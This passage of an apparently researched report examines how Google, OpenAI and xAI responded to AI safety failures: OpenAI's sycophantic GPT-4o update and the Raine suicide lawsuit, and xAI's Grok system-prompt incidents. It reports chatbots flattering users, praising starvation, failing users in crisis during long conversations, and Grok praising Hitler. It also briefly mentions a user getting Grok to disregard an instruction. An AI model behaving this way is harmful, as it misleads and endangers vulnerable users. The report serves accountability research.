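Google also improved on outside testing, though less completely. Before Google finished Gemini 3 Pro, outsiders tested a similar earlier version. When it announced the model, Google named Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as independent assessors and said it had given the UK institute early access. But the part of the safety report on chemical and biological risks refers only to "the third party evaluator(s)", so readers cannot tell which organisation produced those findings. Google also did not give the testing dates that the letter had asked for.

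The main alternative explanation, besides criticism, is new law, which fits the later releases better than the earlier ones. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it. The model card Google published on the day it released Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore weak evidence that the company was still responding to its critics.

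Gemini 3 Pro came out six weeks before that duty began, but after the governor had signed the law, so Google may have been preparing for it. European rules for general-purpose models also began to apply on 2 August 2025, the day after Deep Think's release. In its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google refers to its "systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes", and "systemic risk" is the EU AI Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models. The European rules probably influenced how Google organised the report, but they are less likely to explain why Google published it so promptly, since they mainly require companies to document risks for regulators.

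The extra testing of Deep Think is harder to attribute to the law, because Google promised it in May, more than two months before either set of rules applied. The criticism probably played a part, since the promise came only weeks after the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's stated reason was that Deep Think was "defining the frontier", but it had claimed the same lead for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and released that model without a model card.

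## OpenAI's replies over ChatGPT's flattery and users in crisis, 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, but it made the chatbot so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. In August, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI responded with unusually frank posts and new safeguards, but its defence in court was hard to reconcile with some of what it had published.

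Researchers call a model sycophantic if it praises users or agrees with them when it should not. Much of ChatGPT's flattery was merely silly, but some was dangerous. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, ChatGPT provided affirmations in praise of going hungry when someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

### How users' ratings made the model sycophantic

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how it updates a model. It starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on good answers written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many prompts, OpenAI scores the answers, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

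The score combines several "reward signals" with different weights. They cover things like whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them.

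OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave to its training signals, but an invented example shows how a user-approval signal can change a model. In this example, someone asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer gets 8 out of 10 for quality and 4 for user approval, while a flattering one gets 5 and 9. If quality counts for 90% of the score, the honest answer scores higher, at 7.6 to 5.4. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, at 7 to 6, and the model learns to flatter.

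OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes in the update had together weakened the "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT use what a person told it in earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

None of OpenAI's tests of the combined update was well suited to catching the problem. Its offline evaluations, sets of prompts run before launch, covered mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, but none measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered deliberate misuse, but a sycophantic model can harm users who have no bad intentions.

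OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. Those who received the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI should have given this result little weight, because the test measured much the same approval that the training had just begun to reward more heavily.

Some employees who try out each model by hand thought this one felt "slightly off". Their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh a vague objection against good metrics, and its process for reviewing a model's general behaviour was less formal than its process for other safety risks. It launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

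### The rollback and the two post-mortems

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could check this change.

OpenAI published its first post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and the longer one three days later:

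| | 29 April | 2 May |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Too much weight on short-term feedback | Several changes, including the new ratings signal, that together weakened the main reward signal |
| Warnings before launch | Not mentioned | Some testers were uneasy, and OpenAI launched anyway |
| Gap in testing | A general promise of more evaluations | No launch test tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time |
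| Possible harm | Discomfort and distress | Also mental health problems, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour |
| Main promises | Better training and system prompts, more user testing, a choice of personalities | Behaviour problems can block a launch; sycophancy tests; an optional "alpha" test with volunteers in some cases; notice of even subtle updates |

The developer Simon Willison had called the first post "relatively thin". Willison (2025) was delighted with the second and compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage. The second post's most important admission was that OpenAI had overruled a warning. Readers of the first post could have thought the episode was a purely technical mistake. Complaints like Willison's may have prompted the fuller account, but OpenAI also had three more days to investigate.

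OpenAI promised to block a launch over qualitative concerns "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". This policy would have stopped the April update, but outsiders can hardly check whether OpenAI follows it because they see only the models it releases. OpenAI also promised to announce updates and list their known limitations, which is easier to check. In October, it said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models.

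Concern about sycophancy continued after the rollback, which had removed only the April update. People had been confiding in GPT-4o long before then. Georgetown Law published a brief, *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI*, that summer after The New York Times described how a chatbot's answers had sent people "spiraling".

### The Raine family's lawsuit and OpenAI's admission

According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, Adam Raine, a Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon discussed suicidal thoughts with it. He died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, so the version he last used was probably the one OpenAI restored at the end of the month.

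His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued on 26 August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) names Altman as well as the company, and its claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods and drew him deeper into despair, whereas a trusted person might have encouraged him to get professional help.

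The parents' lawyers also said they would prove that OpenAI had rushed ChatGPT to market for profit (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). The Washington Post had already reported a year earlier that OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's safety tests to meet a launch date.

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) on the day Adam Raine's family sued it, as Watwe noted in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI did not name him in the post, but wrote that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led it to speak sooner than planned. It conceded that in long conversations "parts of the model’s safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI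 added that its software for blocking harmful content sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

OpenAI's admission that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges was damaging that day because the family's case concerned months of conversation. It also showed a gap in outside testing. Fortune (2025) described a new study of chatbots' answers to questions about suicide, in which the researchers acknowledged that they had not tried any back-and-forth conversation and so had tested the chatbots only in short exchanges.

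OpenAI said it was strengthening the safeguards in long conversations and researching how to recognise a risk mentioned in an earlier chat. It promised parental controls "soon". It also wrote that it did not tell the police about users at risk of self-harm, out of respect for their privacy.

### Parental controls and rules for teenagers

A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI set out a plan for the next 120 days. The company would switch conversations that showed acute distress to its reasoning models, which take longer to answer and followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests.

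OpenAI also described a council of experts in mental health, youth development and human-computer interaction, which it had begun convening earlier that year. The council would advise on products, research and policy, but OpenAI would still make the decisions. Like the first version of the Safety and Security Committee in 2024, it could make recommendations but could not stop a release.

On 16 September, Altman (2025) acknowledged in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that the three aims in the title conflict. He wanted adults to have strong privacy and wide freedom, so ChatGPT would, for example, help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. For users under 18, safety would come first, and ChatGPT would not discuss suicide even in fiction. If a teenager had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities.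 OpenAI had reversed, for teenagers, the position on police referrals it had taken three weeks earlier.

The rules work only if OpenAI knows who is a teenager. OpenAI said in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), also from 16 September, that it was developing a system to estimate whether a user was over or under 18. Altman explained that the system would rely on how people use ChatGPT. In doubtful cases OpenAI would apply the teenage rules and let adults prove their age, in some places with an identity document. A mistake could mean that an adult has to hand over private papers or that a teenager goes without protection.

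OpenAI released the parental controls on 29 September. According to *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent and a teenager link their accounts after one invites the other. The teenager then automatically gets stricter limits on graphic content and on sexual or violent roleplay. The parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off memory, voice or image generation. If OpenAI's systems detect signs of possible self-harm, trained staff review the case and alert the parents by email, text message and phone notification if the teenager seems to be in acute distress.

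The main weakness is that the teenager has to accept the link and can later undo it, although the parent then receives a notice. A teenager who is hiding suicidal thoughts from his parents has reason to refuse the link or open a second account. OpenAI warned that the safeguards "can be bypassed". The families who most needed the alerts might therefore never receive them. Age prediction would at best apply the content rules to their children.

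The Raines' lawsuit probably hastened ChatGPT's parental controls. OpenAI said the controls were coming "soon" on the day the family sued, then promised on 2 September to release them within a month, and met that deadline. In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, Vaishnavi J (2025) counted three OpenAI posts on teenagers in two weeks. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025) also places the controls after the lawsuit.

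The family's lawsuit was one of several pressures on OpenAI, and the public record does not show how much each one contributed to the new parental controls. OpenAI said it had begun building tools for families earlier in the year. It also consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware about the controls while both could still oppose its restructuring plan. Meta, under separate criticism, was also tightening its chatbots' rules for teenagers.

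### Altman's plan to relax the restrictions

On 14 October, about two weeks after the controls appeared, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would become less restrictive for adults. PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025) reports his admission that the company's caution over mental health had made the chatbot "less useful/enjoyable" for many people without such problems. He wrote that OpenAI had now been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases.

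Newswav's *ChatGPT will now let users make erotica* reported that a new version of ChatGPT would have a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o and could "act like a friend" if the user wanted. Verified adults would also be able to get erotica from December. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) suggested that the move could help OpenAI sell subscriptions.

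Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* (2025) reports that, after criticism and mockery online, Altman said OpenAI had "no plan to change" its mental health policies and would treat users in crisis very differently from others. This was consistent with his September post, in which he argued for giving adults more freedom.

There is a fair case for the policy, because most adults are not in crisis and heavy restrictions can make a chatbot refuse legitimate requests. But the policy depends on telling distressed users apart from everyone else, which OpenAI said later that month was difficult. A chatbot that acts like a friend could also encourage the emotional reliance the company was trying to reduce. Altman gave no data in his post to support the claim that OpenAI had mitigated the problem.

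### How many users showed signs of a crisis

OpenAI published data on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), covering three kinds of problem:

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Desired behaviour in hard test conversations, earlier GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
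| The same test, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in undesired answers from GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and more than 900 million by February 2026. For a user base between those sizes, 0.15% is 750,000 to 1.35 million people a week whose conversations included explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

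To make the estimates, OpenAI defined each problem in detail, had outside experts review the definitions, and measured how often matching conversations occurred in ChatGPT. Such conversations are rare, so even a good detector raises many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 conversations in a million are dangerous, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags one in every 1,000 harmless conversations. It will flag 900 dangerous conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than half of its alarms will be false. A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but miss more people in danger.

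OpenAI called the figures initial and warned that they might change materially as its methods improved. The figures are based on signs in conversations, not diagnoses. The three groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people twice. The figures also do not show whether ChatGPT helped these people, harmed them or made no difference.

The evidence of improvement comes from OpenAI's own tests, which used its own definition of a good answer. The company chose the test conversations because they were hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers and agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether an answer was desirable. OpenAI reported their findings only as a fall in undesirable answers relative to GPT-4o, so readers cannot tell how often either model failed. Google's first model card for Gemini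 2.5 Pro had the same problem.

The improvements OpenAI reported also started from a low base. In its August post, OpenAI said that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. Two months later, it reported that an August version of GPT-5 had behaved as desired in only 27% of the hard conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems.

OpenAI also tested long conversations, which it had conceded in August were a weakness, and estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a difficult set of them. Altman was therefore right that the company had made progress. But in the main test on suicide and self-harm, responses still failed to meet OpenAI's own standard in about one in eleven difficult conversations.

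### What OpenAI argued in court

On 25 November OpenAI filed its answer to the Raines' complaint and denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the chatbot. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes that the company also cited its terms of use, which forbid asking for advice about self-harm and tell users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of truth.

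OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The company also pointed to his mental health before he used ChatGPT, and said he had told the chatbot that other people did not respond when he asked them for help.

OpenAI gave the public a gentler account that day in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). It offered the family its "deepest sympathies" and said its court filing included "difficult facts" about Adam's life, but did not mention the argument about misuse. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

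The claim in OpenAI's filing that Adam's use was unforeseeable is the hardest to reconcile with what the company wrote in August. OpenAI said then that since early 2023 it had trained its models to respond with empathy when someone says they want to hurt themselves, and not to give instructions for self-harm. It had therefore foreseen such conversations. The claim may be largely routine, however, because defendants often protect their options by listing every defence that might apply.

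The 100 referrals are easier to reconcile with OpenAI's August post, which gave the example of a chatbot that correctly mentions a hotline but fails many messages later. A large number of referrals would show that the safeguard often worked, but not what ChatGPT wrote the rest of the time. Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* quotes Edelson as saying that the company had no explanation for its chatbot's behaviour in the last hours of Adam's life. He also accused OpenAI of twice changing its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, to require ChatGPT to engage in discussions of self-harm.

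OpenAI could admit a general weakness and deny that it caused this death without contradicting itself. The full conversations are the best evidence of whether it did. The company complained that the family had quoted them selectively, but it submitted them to the court under seal because they were sensitive. According to an update to OpenAI's post, by 17 December the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed, and the court would decide what became public.

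The Decoder reported that an OpenAI developer had meanwhile described GPT-4o as "insufficiently aligned". The remark was one employee's opinion of a model the company was defending in court, and it was not about what had happened to Adam Raine.

### Safeguards and lawsuits in 2026

OpenAI missed its December 2025 date for launching erotica. It began rolling out age prediction in January 2026 and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February. This ended the risk from that model within the app, but it also meant that researchers could no longer use the app to test the model at issue in most of the lawsuits.

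In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families" with the parental controls. It did not say how many accounts families had linked, how many alerts it had sent or how often those alerts were justified.

Some plans from August 2025 took longer. In May 2026 OpenAI announced in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) that adult users can name a friend or relative, whom the company may notify if its software and reviewers detect a serious risk. OpenAI also introduced short safety summaries, which give ChatGPT context about risks that become clear only over time. It reported that, again in its own tests, these summaries improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases.

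Outsiders can easily confirm that the controls exist, but it is harder to test whether they work. A tester would have to simulate a teenager in crisis, check whether an alert arrived in time, and continue some conversations for hundreds of messages. The published evidence still comes mainly from OpenAI.

Seven more families and users sued OpenAI in November 2025, and in early 2026 a California court brought together twelve cases, including the Raines', in San Francisco. One judge now handles the preparations for trial, but the order did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the request for coordination, which covered eight of the cases. Five concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

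In April, a federal judge let another lawsuit continue, brought by the family of a man who killed his mother and then himself. The family says ChatGPT fed his delusions. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, OpenAI had argued that the case duplicated one in state court, and the judge ruled only on that argument.

Much in the California cases may depend on whether ChatGPT is legally a product, because traditional product liability law does not cover services. OpenAI has called it a "software based service" in those cases, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), although another court had treated a rival's chatbot as a product. On its website, OpenAI filed the sycophancy post-mortem under "Product". That label does not settle the legal question, but the contrast is typical of how differently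 the company has written for courts and for the public.

OpenAI has also denied a duty to warn. In a Florida case over a mass shooting at a university, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The state of Florida has also sued the company and Altman. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* predicts more suits based on product design and failure to warn.

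Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that also represents the Raines, announced three more lawsuits on 16 October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April, after OpenAI had introduced most of its new safeguards for teenagers. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents allege that ChatGPT had information showing his age, that he asked it directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that nobody alerted them.

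No court has tested these allegations. If the family had not linked their accounts, OpenAI's alert system would have had no parent to notify, even if it detected the danger. In September 2025, Altman had written that OpenAI would try to reach the parents of any user under 18 who had suicidal thoughts, and he did not limit this promise to families with linked accounts.

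## xAI's replies to Grok's outbursts and the publication of its system prompts

xAI's chatbot Grok caused three scandals in 2025, and each time the company blamed the instructions it had given the model, whereas OpenAI traced ChatGPT's flattery mainly to changes in training. In February, Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, and in July it praised Hitler. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the May incident, and outsiders soon used them to check the company's explanation of the July one.

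A developer can change a chatbot's answers for all users at once by editing one line of its system prompt, whereas retraining the model takes much longer. The prompt is therefore useful for quick repairs, but a careless or malicious edit takes effect just as quickly. xAI used the prompt for a repair after Grok 3 named Trump in February 2025 as someone who deserved the death penalty. The company added a line that stopped Grok from commenting on such cases and promised a permanent fix later, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

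### February: the sources Grok had to ignore

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025, and it soon began naming Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. Within days, users found a new instruction in its system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". VentureBeat reported that one user, who posts as Wyatt Walls, published screenshots and briefly got Grok to disregard the instruction.

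xAI's co-founder and engineering chief, Igor Babuschkin, confirmed the change on X within about a day of the discovery. How long the line had been in place is not public. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes his explanation that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin added that this person had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture", and that Musk had not been involved.

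xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. Babuschkin took this as a sign that "the system is working as it should", since users had caught the problem by reading the prompt. But xAI had not caught it. The employee's previous job also does not explain why one person could change the instructions of a public product without approval. As far as Nolan and The Decoder report, Babuschkin promised no new safeguard.

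Babuschkin called the prompt open in the sense that xAI did not try to stop users from getting Grok to reveal it. The Decoder noted that the prompt contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this instruction was only meant to keep Grok from accidentally repeating the text in its answers, which is plausible. But users still had to get the prompt from Grok and could not be sure they had all of it.

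### May: an "unauthorized modification"

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok account that answers users on X. For several hours, the account made remarks about violence against white South Africans in reply to questions about a baseball player's salary or the renaming of HBO's streaming service. Someone then deleted many of these replies, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

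xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It published an explanation late on 15 May, more than a day and a half after the change. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, and said that someone had circumvented its review process. It did not name the person. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that xAI also did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

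Musk, who grew up in South Africa, often shares claims of violence against white people there, and did so again the day after the incident. That made him an obvious suspect, but it does not show who made the change.

xAI also withheld the altered text, the evidence that would have helped outsiders most. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* reports what Grok gave users as its instructions: to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and reflect it in answers "even if the query is unrelated". Chatbots often invent such things, so this is weak evidence, though an instruction like that would explain why the topic came up in questions about baseball.

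On 15 May Grok also questioned whether the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, saying that numbers can be manipulated for political ends. xAI attributed this to the same unauthorised change, according to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*. By 21 May Grok was again using mainstream academic sources on both subjects.

xAI made three promises in its statement:

1. to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could review every change;
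2. to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review;
3. to set up a team that would respond around the clock to bad answers its automated systems had missed.

### July: the antisemitic posts

Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to overhaul it. On 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. That weekend, xAI added instructions to the published prompt. PolitiFact, citing The Verge, reports that these directed Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated.

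On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI gave three accounts of this in four days. That evening, Grok's account said that xAI was removing the posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). The next day Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which partly blamed the users who had prompted it.

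xAI gave its full explanation late on 11 July, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. xAI apologised "deeply" and blamed an update made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July to an "upstream code path", apparently software that helps assemble the text Grok receives. The company said the update had brought back old instructions that it no longer meant to use, and had run for 16 hours before it switched the account off.

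xAI looked for the cause by running "ablations", removing parts of the system to see whether the problem went away. It said three instructions had together led Grok to match the posts it was replying to, including hate speech. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", the second was to reflect the tone and context of a post, and the third was to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said it had removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

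Only this one of the three explanations had enough technical detail for outsiders to test. It also undercut Musk's version. Users had provoked some of the posts, but Engadget notes that others were unprovoked, and xAI now conceded that its own instructions had made Grok easy to provoke.

### Whether xAI kept the May promises

xAI published the prompts within days, and by November 2025 the repository, as GitHub calls a project's public folder, covered most of what users saw. It contained the prompts for Grok 4 and Grok 3, for the account that replies on X, and for a feature that explains posts, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). It also included text that xAI adds when other developers use Grok in their own software. The speed of the change, and the fact that it addressed a secretly altered prompt, make it very likely that the May scandal caused it.

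The promise about review is much harder to check. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* lists the new checks among xAI's measures but calls them "unspecified", and no outsider has described how they work. The July incident suggests they were too narrow. xAI did not say that anyone had acted without authority in July, so the update had presumably gone through whatever review applied to it. A check on edits to the prompt would not catch a software change that adds old instructions from elsewhere.

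The July incident also gives reason to doubt xAI's round-the-clock monitoring. The sixteen hours that began at 11 p.m. ended at about 3 p.m. the next day, but xAI said it had noticed the bad responses in the morning, so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after the company knew something was wrong. In its first statement, xAI said it had acted "since being made aware of the content" and thanked X's millions of users for helping it find problems quickly. This suggests that users alerted the company, though xAI may have had a monitoring team that was too small or lacked the authority to switch the account off.

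### What the published prompts revealed

The repository keeps old versions, so anyone can compare the prompt before and after a change. That let reporters quote the "politically incorrect" line in July within days of xAI adding it. In February, they had relied on what users could extract from the chatbot.

Outsiders could also check the apology against the published prompt history. On 10 July Simon Willison guessed that the published lines about biased media and politically incorrect claims were to blame. Two days later, after the apology, he found that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in that history. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he concluded that xAI's practice of updating the repository by hand was "clearly not adequate for the job" and that new prompts should appear there automatically.

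The discrepancy is consistent with xAI's explanation, since nobody would have thought to publish instructions that old code had brought back by accident. But if that explanation is correct, Grok ran for 16 hours on instructions that the public could not see, despite a policy meant to prevent this.

xAI's explanation also left out the published line that critics had suspected. The company took out some of the weekend's instructions during the outcry. Yet the revised prompts still told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, now provided that it had "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior* reports. xAI may have been right that this line was harmless, but it did not publish the results of its experiments, so others could not judge.

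The New York Times later tested Grok with the archived prompts. Through xAI's API, reporters asked it 41 political questions from the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, adding the prompts that xAI had used at different times. One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics" when given the prompt of 16 May, The Decoder reports, but gave a definite answer when given the prompt of 6 July. The Times concluded that xAI had systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right.

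Running Grok through xAI's API with and without a few lines of its system prompt is a good way to test how much those lines matter, because only the prompt differs between runs. The test recreates the old Grok only if the API uses the same model that was answering users at the time.

The published prompts also showed minor fixes. In mid-July, xAI found that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and returned the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up Musk's posts. Willison linked to the changes xAI made in response, including a new instruction that answers should come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

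### What a published prompt cannot show

Nobody outside xAI can confirm that the text on GitHub is the text Grok receives. Users can ask Grok for its prompt and compare the two, but the result is hard to interpret. In July 2025 a subscriber to Grok 4 Heavy reported that the chatbot refused to reveal its prompt. Willison first treated this as a retreat from openness, then added that it might be a display error, or that the chatbot might be finding ordinary Grok 4's prompt through a web search. He said outsiders could not tell which.

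The July incident showed how other software can change a model's instructions without any edit to the published file. The automatic publication Willison proposed would help only if it captured the final text, including everything other software had added. Even then, readers would have to trust that xAI applied nothing afterward, such as a filter that blocks certain answers.

Reading a system prompt also doesn't show how the model was trained. In *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), The Decoder describes tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The answers stayed cautious when the reporter rephrased the question. The Decoder suspected deliberate retraining or some other hidden control. Further training for unrelated reasons could have had the same effect,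 and a reader could not tell from the prompt which had happened. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for more openness about such controls.

According to xAI, Grok habitually consulted Musk's posts because it reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, identified xAI as its maker, and searched for the company's views. By this account, the system prompt contained no instruction to look up Musk, so reading it would not have revealed the problem.

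Training may also explain why the July instructions did so much damage. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who thought it "very credulous" to blame a prompt, because small wording changes do not turn other companies' models into Nazis. Bicking may overstate how robust those models are, but he was right that xAI's explanation was incomplete. A well-trained model should refuse to praise Hitler even if its instructions call for an engaging tone. xAI released Grok 4 that same week without a safety report, which might have described how it trained the model to refuse.

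Most of what the public knows about Grok's training comes from leaks. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that Business Insider obtained documents in which xAI told the people who label its training data to mark examples of "woke ideology". Such guidance can shape a model's opinions for months, but it would not appear in the system prompts xAI publishes on GitHub.

### How Anthropic's publication compares

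Anthropic has published the system prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024, nine months before xAI began publishing Grok's, and no scandal preceded the decision. By June 2026, Anthropic's log held four successive versions of the prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three each for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

Anthropic leaves the descriptions of Claude's tools, such as web search, out of the prompts it posts. This omission is substantial because instructions about when and how to search can determine which sources an answer relies on. Readers also cannot independently verify that the posted prompts are the ones in use. Anthropic's record is better mainly because it has kept the log current and has not had to attribute bad behaviour to instructions missing from it.

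Much of the material in such logs is mundane. Willison quotes a passage from Claude's summer 2026 prompt about the US export controls that had led Anthropic to suspend two models for most of June. The model's training data ended before these events, so the prompt was its only source of information about them. Platformer reports that the programmer Drew Breunig found similar patches in a 17,000-word version of Claude's prompt in 2025, including a reminder that Trump was president.

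The other three developers publish no prompts for the models they have on offer. Some companies publish a different kind of document, a specification of how they want a model to behave, which addresses some of what a prompt leaves out:

| Developer | System prompts, mid-2026 | Specification of intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published for website and apps | Published ("constitution") |
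| OpenAI | Not published | Published ("Model Spec") |
| Google DeepMind | Not published | None in detail |
| Meta | Not published | Promised |
| xAI | Published, but not updated since late 2025 | None in detail |

A specification describes what a company is aiming for in training and can run to tens of thousands of words, but the company may not achieve it. A prompt is narrower, but it is part of the deployed system. Understanding why Grok praised Hitler would have required both, but xAI published only the prompts, and not in full.

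Publishing prompts did not make xAI open in other ways. In 2025, the company scored zero for basic information about its model in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, as did OpenAI and Google.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may give officials more information about system prompts than the public gets. Under its safety chapter, companies include the system prompt in the report they write on each model, but the code does not require them to publish it. xAI signed that chapter, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while Meta declined to sign the code.

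### The repository in 2026

xAI stopped keeping up its main promise after about six months. In September 2026, the GitHub page of xAI, which now goes by the name SpaceXAI, gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update to Grok's prompts. That was the day after the release of Grok 4.1. The Future of Life Institute gives December 2025 instead, but on either date the prompts had gone at least eight months without a change.

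xAI was still active on GitHub. It had updated six of its nine public repositories in August or September 2026, including the code of a programming assistant that it opened to the public that year. Grok's prompts are unlikely to have stayed the same, since xAI had rewritten them several times in July 2025 alone. The old text is still online and useful for research on Grok's past behaviour, but users can no longer rely on it to learn Grok's current instructions.

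### Sexualised images and the part regulators played

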